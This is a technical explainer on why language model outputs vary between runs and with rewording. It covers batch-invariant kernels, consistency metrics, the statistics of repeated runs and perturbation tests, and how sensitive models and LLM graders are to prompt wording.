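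In practice they often aren't, partly because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

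*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that parallel calculation on graphics processors (GPUs) does not fully explain why a model's answers vary when nothing has been changed. Many engineers blamed it because the calculations may finish in a different order each time. However, a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculations that produce a model's answer normally include no step that depends on which part finishes first.

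They trace the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch determines how its software divides up each sum. The software may split one long sum among several processor cores to keep them busy when there are few requests, while each core can handle whole sums when there are many. The order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, depends on how many other people are using the service. The server would give the same answers to the same set of requests, but a user cannot see or control the other requests in the batch.

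Horace He and his colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model produces.

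Both birthplaces are correct, so the 80 answers show that the text varied but not how often the model was wrong. Accuracy can also vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which infrastructure differences alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

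### Making runs repeatable, and the price

As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposed rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

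Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, soon added a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports several tests, each run 50 times, on an 8-billion-parameter model. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode produced one output in every test. The average slowdown was about 34% with two of the three attention implementations tested. The deterministic mode also works above temperature zero because it derives its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that the user supplies, so the same input and seed always give the same output. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

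Later projects tried to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request for deterministic output forced a whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It instead enforces determinism only for the requests that need it. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but pads the work to fixed sizes, so that the kernels always add in the same order. On three large models, this gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

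Outputs can still vary after the effect of other users' traffic is removed. Servers often store the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that outputs differed depending on whether the server had reused stored results, even when requests were sent one at a time so that batching could not vary. It also notes that SGLang's published speed tests ran with this cache switched off, so the reported slowdown doesn't include the cache's effect. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to cover the kernels, the scheduler and the cache together, because even a perfectly consistent kernel can produce different outputs if other software gives it different inputs. A shop that rents its model through an online interface can't control any of these components.

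### Agents that use tools

Agents are systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search and databases. A small difference early in a run can lead an agent to search for something else, read other pages and reach a different result. The tools can also change between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies move databases, alter the format of tool responses and revise the documents that agents consult.

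The pages an agent fetches are part of its input, so if a page changes between runs, the second run has a different input even if the user's instruction is the same. To isolate the agent's own variation, a tester can save the tools' responses and replay them. This works only while the agent makes requests that are in the recording. For any other request, the tester needs a live tool or a simulation of one.

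### At least once, every time, or the same result

For tasks with a clear pass or fail, two common measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has success rate p and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and a system's score is the average over all tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. Pass^k suits a shop whose customers each get one answer.

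Rabanser and colleagues also define an outcome-consistency score, the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate. It is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The score rescales the probability that two runs have the same outcome. That probability is p² + (1 − p)², and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². In one of their illustrations, an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five attempts at the same request and denies it in two. A success rate of 0.6 gives a score of 0.04.

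Two systems with the same average can have very different scores:

| | System A: succeeds 80% of the time on every task | System B: always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

System A could fail on any task, so System B is easier to use safely if its owner can identify the tasks it fails and send them to a person. But a system that fails every task also scores 1.

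### Why five runs overstate consistency

A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and put the observed success rate into the formula, which makes systems look more consistent than they are. With K independent runs, the expected score for a task is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

For p = 0.8 and K = 5, this is 0.36 + 0.128 = 0.488. A task that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0 but scores 0.2 on average, because five runs cannot split evenly.

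If S is the average score from K runs per task, an unbiased estimate is (K·S − 1)/(K − 1). With five runs, an observed score of 0.488 becomes 0.36, and 0.70 becomes 0.625. The correction doesn't change the order of the systems if they all had the same number of runs, but comparing an uncorrected score from five runs with one from twenty would favour the system with five. Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in the consistency calculation that readers of an earlier preprint had found, but the published formula still uses the biased variance.

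The same problem affects pass^k. If a task succeeds in four out of five runs, estimating pass^4 as 0.8⁴ gives 0.41. But only one of the five possible groups of four runs contains no failures, so the unbiased estimate for that task is 0.2. Averaged over many tasks with a true success rate of 0.8, the unbiased estimate gives the correct value of 0.41.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed, which removed deliberate sampling from those results. They acknowledge that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher temperature. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, offered no such setting and ran with their providers' defaults, so the scores don't measure the same kinds of variation for every model.

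### When variety is useful

A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would be consistent but not much use. Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection but reply that developers can leave out or give less weight to any measure that conflicts with a system's purpose. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general, on the grounds that variability is valuable in itself.

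The objection is a good reason not to require identical text, but a much weaker reason not to require consistent success. A tool that suggests ten usable product names in every run has perfect pass^k and outcome consistency, even if the names differ each time. A system can also be repeatable and still give varied answers. With seeded sampling, a writer can try twenty seeds to get twenty drafts, and a tester can later reproduce any one of them.

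### Where to spend a fixed number of runs

Run-to-run variation is only one reason why a test score is uncertain. The score would also have been different with other tasks, other wordings or another grader. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the effects of tasks and runs. For N tasks with R runs each, the variance of the average score is

(b + w/R)/N,

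where b is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same task. System A has b = 0 and w = 0.16, and System B has the reverse. After one run of each of 100 tasks, both scores have a standard error of 4 points, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. Five runs per task reduce it to 1.8 points for System A but leave it at 4 for System B.

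This treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population. If the tester cares only about these 100 tasks, the term b drops out and System B's score has no sampling error. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the fixed test from accuracy on the wider population.

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models that were much closer to System B. They ran each model five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompts and a target temperature of 0.3. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice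 the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. Repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

For a system with 80% average success and the ratio of w to b that they measured, 0.28, 600 runs give these results:

| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error |
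|---|---|
| 20 × 30 | 7.9 points |
| 200 × 3 | 2.6 points |
| 600 × 1 | 1.6 points |

If new tasks cost nothing, one run per task gives the most precise estimate. If a task costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is √(c·w/b), where w is the variance between runs of the same task and b is the variance between tasks. When w/b is about 0.28, five runs are best if writing and checking a task costs as much as about 88 runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, because b and w can't be estimated separately from one run per task.

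Messing extends the calculation to wordings and graders. Many tests use a language model as the grader, and such a grader has its own tendencies. In simplified form, leaving out the interactions, the variance is

task variance/N + wording variance/V + grader variance/M + run variance/(N·V·M·R),

for V wordings and M graders. Extra runs shrink only the last term, which is often small already. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety test, differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and graders' disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three graders and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

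On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no grader, differences between tasks accounted for about 80% of the variance and differences in wording for 2.7%. The 2.7% depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter, because many of the answers were too long and were cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

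Regrading with the same grader is less useful than using a different one, because repetition can't remove that grader's bias. The results of *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which kept the same set of graders throughout, fit this. Variance between a model's responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between repeated gradings, so the paper recommends collecting more responses before regrading more. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses several graders without extra calls by rotating through them, so that each scores an equal share of the responses and their differences from the panel's average cancel out.

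This advice is for estimating an average over many tasks. The shop, however, claims that none of fifty rewordings of a single question lowers the share of correct answers by more than 3 points. To check that, it needs to run every wording many times. If the true share is 90%, the standard error is 3 points after 100 runs and still almost 1 point after 1,000.

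## How is the effect of a small input change tested?

To test a small input change, a tester runs the original and the changed input many times each, grades the answers, and compares the difference with a limit set in advance. For the returns assistant, the steps could be:

1. State the intended use: customers type questions about returns in English on the shop's website, and the assistant runs at its usual temperature.
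2. Choose the perturbations and their strength, such as fifty rewordings with up to two typing errors each.
3. Check that "30 days" is still the right answer to every rewording, before looking at any of the assistant's replies.
4. Set the limit, such as a fall of 3 percentage points in the share of correct answers, and fix the number of runs.
5. Run the original and the rewordings in alternation, so that a change on the server during the test affects them all.
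6. Grade every answer by the same rules, without telling the grader which wording produced it.
7. Report the size of the fall with a confidence interval.

Testers can change an input in many ways besides adding typing errors or rewording it. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that generates perturbations, also lists translation into another language and back, and negations that keep the meaning. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires testers to examine perturbations separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. The assistant might cope with an unusual phrasing or a typing error alone but fail when a question contains both.

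*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) recommends a protocol that takes less compute, with at least 100 prompts and ten variants of each, all run at temperature zero. This test is narrower because it can miss a rise in wrong answers at the temperature the shop uses.

### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

If a rewording changes the correct answer, a system that responds correctly will be marked wrong. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students checked 800 perturbed questions from four datasets. Depending on the dataset, they judged that 91% to 99% of the questions still had the same answer. On the dataset with the lowest percentage, a system that answers every question correctly could therefore be marked wrong on 9% of them.

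Metamorphic tests compare the outputs for an original and a changed input, and need no answer key. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, with an average failure rate of 18%. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 reported failures, of which only 62% were real. Faulty input changes were the most common cause of false alarms. If 62% of the failures in the 2026 paper were real, its true failure rate would be about 11%.

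Software that swaps words for synonyms can easily damage a question. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, told a language model to replace words but keep technical terms. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original is the name of Maslow's theory, so even a student who knew the theory might hesitate. Word swaps lowered average accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, by 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for changes in sentence structure, but some of the larger drop may come from damaged questions.

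People who check altered prompts need a precise question to answer. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three people rated whether two prompts required the same task, and their ratings largely agreed. This shows that they read the prompts alike, but they could all have overlooked the same problem. The annotators for *Brittlebench* (2026) instead judged whether a perturbation had changed or removed information needed to reach the original answer. A test with an answer key depends on that information being preserved. Some of the paraphrases they rated were deliberately bad, to test whether they could spot a real change in meaning.

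### When the answer should change

An assistant that ignored the question and always answered "30 days" would pass every test described so far. To catch this, the tester adds edits that should change the answer. If a customer bought a kettle on 3 March, the assistant should accept a return on 28 March but refuse one on 15 April. If opened goods have a limit of 14 days, adding "not" to "I have opened the box" should change the answer from 14 days to 30.

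ISO/IEC's draft recommends minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the feature under test. If a tester changed the date in an input and also replaced "kettle" with "swimsuit", they could not tell which edit changed the answer.

A pair should count as passed only if both answers are right. An assistant that accepts every return would get half the kettle questions right but pass no pairs. An assistant with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would pass 81% of pairs. *SCORE* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to test question-answering systems, with paraphrases that should not change the answer and changes of hazard or place that should.

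### Ways to score the difference

Suppose the assistant answers 90% of a set of questions correctly in their original wording, and 92%, 90%, 89%, 87% and 72% when they are reworded in five other styles.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy (original minus average of the rewordings) | 4 points | the one bad wording has little effect |
| Ratio of accuracies (average of the rewordings divided by original) | 0.96 | a large rise in errors can look small |
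| Worst wording | 72% | depends on how many wordings the tester tries |
| Spread (best minus worst) | 20 points | depends on how many wordings the tester tries |
| Flips (share of items whose result changes) | needs the result of each item | some items flip by chance |

The ratio accounts for the starting accuracy. Falls from 90% to 78% and from 30% to 18% are both 12 percentage points, but the ratios are 0.87 and 0.60 because the weaker system has lost a larger share of its correct answers. The ratio is less useful for very accurate systems. A fall from 99% to 98% gives a ratio of 0.99, although the number of errors has doubled.

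A stricter version of the worst-wording measure finds the worst wording of each question separately. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes one such benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, on which even strong models did much worse with their worst prompts, and those prompts were often unpredictable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which the gap between the best and worst wording was 45 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model that is now old.

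Chance alone can make one wording look worse than the others. If all fifty rewordings have a true accuracy of 90% and the tester runs each one 100 times, the lowest score will be about 83% on average, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores will be about 13 points. To avoid mistaking this gap for an effect of wording, the tester can find the worst wording in one batch of runs and then measure its accuracy in a fresh batch.

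### What an average hides

If a rewording turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right on a 100-item test, accuracy doesn't change, but 20% of the items have flipped. For a shop, this could mean that customers asking about shoes now get wrong answers, while those asking about kettles get right ones.

Flip counts depend on which changes count as flips. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from right to wrong, which would give 10% in this example. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, count any change of answer, so an item that moves from one wrong answer to another would raise their figure above 20%. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the share of items whose prediction is the same under every prompt template. Adding templates can lower that share but never raise it, so a figure from five templates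 isn't comparable with one from twenty.

Answers also flip between runs when the wording has not changed. If every item has a 90% chance of a right answer on each run, two runs of the original wording will differ in correctness on about 18% of items, so a flip rate of 20% after a rewording would be unremarkable. If two runs of the original differed on only 4% of items, the same 20% would be strong evidence of an effect. The tester therefore has to run the original wording at least twice.

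### How many runs are enough?

Suppose 90 out of 100 runs of the original question are correct, and 78 out of 100 runs of a rewording. The fall is 12 points, with a standard error of

√(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100) = 0.051,

or about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval is the fall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about 2 to 22 points. The rewording probably lowers accuracy, but the tester can't say whether the damage is slight or severe.

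If the two scores instead come from 100 different items, each run once with each wording, the tester can compare each item's two results. If 15 items went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, the interval narrows to between 4 and 20 points. Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test, which also compares each item with itself and uses only the items whose result changed.

Small effects need far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

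n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs of each wording. This gives about 140 runs for a fall from 90% to 78%, and about 3,800 for a fall from 90% to 88%. Comparing the same items can reduce the number. If the rewording makes 3% of items go from right to wrong and 1% go the other way, about 780 items are enough to detect the 2-point fall.

To show that the fall is less than 3 points, the shop needs the upper end of its interval for the fall to be below 3 points. Finding no significant difference proves little, since 100 runs of each wording would miss a real fall of 2 points more than 90% of the time. If a rewording has no effect, about 1,240 runs each of the original and the rewording give it an 80% chance of passing, using a one-sided 95% interval. About 3,600 runs of each wording, or some 185,000 in total, are enough for an 80% chance that all fifty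 such rewordings pass.

Testing many rewordings also makes false alarms more likely. If none of the fifty has any effect, and the tests are independent with a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each rewording is tested at a 0.1% threshold. This raises the number of runs from 3,800 to about 8,300. A tester searching for any harmful rewording needs this correction. The shop doesn't need it to claim that all fifty pass, because a rewording beyond the limit would still have at most about a 5% chance of passing its own test.

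### Comparing free-text answers

Some text, such as medical advice or a letter to a customer, has no answer key, so a tester can't count correct answers. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) proposed distribution-based perturbation analysis for such cases. The tester samples the same number of answers to the original input and to the changed input. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the answers are. The effect size is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution of similarities for pairs within the original set and the distribution for pairs with one answer from each set.

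Suppose ten runs of the original returns question give "30 days" nine times and "14 days" once, while ten runs of a rewording give each answer five times. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones, 80% of the pairs within the original set match, but only 50% of the pairs across the two sets do. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. The tester randomly splits the twenty answers into two groups of ten, recalculates the effect size, and repeats this many times. About 7% of the random splits produce an effect at least as large as the original, so the p-value is 0.07. Ten runs of each wording are therefore too few to establish even this 40-point fall in "30 days" answers at the 5% level.

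The 2024 version of the method shuffled the similarities, which is a problem because they are not independent. One unusual answer affects every pair it belongs to. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead shuffles the answers and recalculates the similarities each time, which makes the p-value valid.

The method can still miss large changes. Suppose the assistant answers "30 days" and "14 days" equally often, and a rewording makes it always answer "30 days". About half the pairs within the original set match, and so do half the pairs across the sets, so the effect size is close to zero. Similarities within the reworded set would reveal the change, because all of those pairs match, but the method doesn't use them.

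The effect size also needs a reference point. Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a healthcare question. For GPT-4, the doctor instruction had a non-significant effect of 0.22, and the comedian instruction had a significant effect of 0.32. A tester who saw only the 0.22 might have taken it for a real shift.

Results depend heavily on the embedding model. With OpenAI's ada-002, three of eight role instructions had a significant effect. With each of three other embedding models, all eight did, including "Act as a doctor". Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the comedian and child instructions had the largest effects under the three alternatives, so the largest changes were fairly consistent across embeddings. But whether a medical role had a significant effect depended on the embedding used. A tester should therefore choose the embedding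 in advance and check that it separates answers whose differences matter to users, such as "30 days" and "14 days".

The method can also test whether a system responds to the right edits. Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on heart disease and edited the requests. Some edits should not have changed the advice, such as a new patient name, and others should have, such as a cholesterol level that put the patient in a different risk group. The researchers measured how often the test detected a change for each kind of edit. Phi-3 did best when the tolerance for false alarms was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best when it was 5%. Detecting a change doesn't show that the new advice is correct, so the method can't replace grading.

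### Harmless changes as a yardstick

All these significance tests start from the null hypothesis that the perturbation has no effect. That hypothesis is rarely true for language models, and with enough runs a tester can reject it for almost any edit. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 runs of each question, the model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them. One caption in the paper gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not have been the only difference.

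Acharyya and colleagues replace the single original question with a set of wordings that the user considers equivalent. Their composite null hypothesis is that the new wording's share of "yes" answers lies within the range that these harmless wordings produce. The tester samples m wordings from the set, estimates the share p̂ⱼ for each, and calculates the distance from the new wording's share p̂′ to the nearest of them:

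T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|.

If T exceeds a threshold, the tester concludes that the new wording has a larger effect than harmless rewording does. Suppose harmless rewordings of the returns question get between 87% and 93% of answers correct, and the threshold is 2 points. A new wording at 88% is within 2 points of a harmless one, so it doesn't count as a real shift, even though 3,800 runs would probably be enough to detect its difference from the original's 90%. A wording at 84% does count, because it is 3 points from the nearest harmless one.

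This version of the test handles only yes-or-no answers and needs a large number of responses. In the Fisher experiment, the smallest sample that guaranteed a false-alarm rate of at most 10% was two million responses. The full experiment used over 20 million, which took about 100 hours on one high-end processor and cost about $200. That is practical for a small model with one-word answers, but not for an agent that takes ten minutes per task. The guarantee also assumes that the shares are spread evenly over the harmless range, but those for the Fisher questions were not.

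Yang and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea, comparing the effect of a targeted edit with the average effect of paraphrases. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer at a statistically indistinguishable rate of 14.1%, so the gender-swap result is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

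The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the targeted edit. On one medical question, Yang and colleagues found that the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens increased from 5% to 60%. With paraphrases matched this way, only 5 of 120 tests on an earlier medical dataset showed a significant effect of gender or writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect of the edit exceeded the variation between repeated runs of the original, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

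These null results don't prove that the models ignore gender. The medical dataset had only 100 cases, and any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have made a real effect of gender harder to detect. To check that their method could detect an obvious effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller of their two models changed its answer in 87% of cases. They found that counting changed answers can miss small shifts in probability. In a test with professional biographies, changing a man's biography to a woman's reduced Qwen3-32B's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%, yet gender swaps changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

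Comparing an edit with harmless rewordings shows whether its effect is unusual, but a fragile system can pass this test. If harmless rewordings move the returns assistant's accuracy anywhere between 60% and 95%, a new wording that scores 62% is within the normal range and passes. A shop that wants to know whether customers can rely on the assistant however they phrase a question would still count the 35-point range as a failure.

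## How sensitive are current language models to wording and format?

Rewording a question or changing a prompt's layout usually moves a recent language model's average score by a few percentage points, but it can change the results of many more individual questions. Early studies found larger effects, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, describes two of these studies. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, with the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023. Mizrahi and colleagues collected over 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

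A model's accuracy on a single question could be just as sensitive to wording. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) describes a maths problem that a model solved in 5% of attempts with the original wording and in 100% with a paraphrase.

Model rankings changed less in a later study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which used a language model to write five paraphrases of each of about 54,000 benchmark questions. Scores fell significantly, but the rankings stayed largely the same, according to the summary in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

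### Wrong answers or wrong grading?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how testers grade answers. One common method, rigid matching, accepts only answers in a fixed form, such as "Answer: B", and marks "The second option is right" as wrong. In another, likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing and the tester counts the option it gives the highest probability. A model that was about to write "The answer is B" gives most of its probability to "The", so the comparison depends on the small probability left for A, B, C and D.

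Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. This scoring method also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order.

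A good rule-based program can work as well as a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and got a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as with the language model.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the criticism of likelihood scoring. Rewording the answer options of an easier science test made 102 of a small model's wrong answers right and 149 of its right answers wrong, but lowered its score by only 1.9 points. In one case, the model chose the correct option only after its wording changed from "charge of -3" to "negative three charge".

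The evidence for stable rankings is weaker on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the four open-weight models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, and a clear gap in ability between the two groups would be enough to raise it.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. The template therefore changed the result for about a quarter of the questions even with human graders, though Hua and colleagues interpret this as minimal variation. The share of questions with consistent results was 52% on GPQA Diamond and highest, at 88%, on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems,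 because a model that is nearly always wrong also gets consistent results. GPT-4.1-mini, the model used for SimpleQA, answered only 16% of its questions correctly in Faghih and colleagues' test.

A correct answer in the wrong format can also be a failure if other software has to read it. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* gives the example of a patient with chronic lung disease. After a change of vocabulary, the model still gave the right diagnosis but no longer used the field names the prompt had asked for.

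That study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 medical exam questions, reworded with synonyms and changes of sentence structure. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% after structural changes. The paper's conclusion calls this a fall in accuracy, but a valid response isn't necessarily correct. With only 100 questions, a fall of 5 points has a margin of error of about 5 points. Some substitutions were faulty, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". These results don't support the paper's broad claim that rewording makes medical models dangerously unpredictable.

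### Rewording the question itself

Hua and colleagues left the questions unchanged, so their results don't show what happens when users phrase the same question differently. Faghih and colleagues tested rephrased questions on 13 models, using two factual and two mathematical benchmarks with free-text answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a language model and a second program checked that each one asked for the same information as the original. The models answered without deliberate sampling, although that doesn't remove all variation between runs.

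These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original result differs from the most common result | Wordings give at least two different results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
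| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Average accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed across different wordings, but results differed for nearly a third of the questions. Rigid answer matching can't explain this, because the grading allowed for different phrasings.

Faghih and colleagues emphasise larger figures, up to 23% of questions in the fourth column and 47% in the fifth. These come from small models, and some are easy to misread. The factual benchmarks have three possible results: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 1.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its original result differed from the most common one for 21.8%. Almost all of these differences must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt.

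Faulty paraphrases may explain part of the effect. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that the two asked the same thing 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, the six models that started above 93% each lost an average of 4 to 6 points. Taking each model's most common result across the wordings reduced the loss to less than 2 points. A few faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern, since they would make every model fail on the same wordings but rarely change the majority. However, Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several graders didn't change their conclusions.

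When the models failed a question in its original wording, they often answered it correctly in at least one other wording. In some cases, counting these successes raised the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the models have knowledge they don't retrieve consistently, though lucky guesses on one of several wordings would produce the same pattern.

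As a remedy, they also had the model paraphrase the question several times before answering. This increased the number of correct answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models, but most of them also gave many more wrong answers because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. GPT-4.1, however, gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers.

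### Rewording the grader's instructions

When a language model is the grader, the wording of its grading prompt may also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five grading models with five equivalent wordings of each set of instructions, across 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, for a total of 825 conditions. The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

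When the model graders ran five times with the same instructions at a temperature near zero, their agreement (kappa) was 0.89. Rewording the instructions lowered it to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the averages in its table. Even 0.40 is about as low as the kappa for repeated runs of one wording at a temperature of 0.7. Ten human graders who worked with the same set of reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

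The effect depended on the task. Kappa averaged 0.69 when the graders checked whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, 0.47 when they compared it with a reference answer, and 0.28 when they judged the general quality of a response.

Hua and colleagues' graders also compared answers with a reference, but they only decided whether the two matched. The graders in the *Prompt Lottery* study scored answers from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement. Hua and colleagues also kept their grader's instructions nearly constant, and their human graders largely agreed with its judgments. Graders' sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't refute Hua and colleagues' result for a fixed grader, but two laboratories that word their grading prompts differently may get different scores for the same answers.

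The choice of grading model can also affect measured sensitivity. In Hua and colleagues' ARC-Challenge test, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 2 points when Gemini graded its own.

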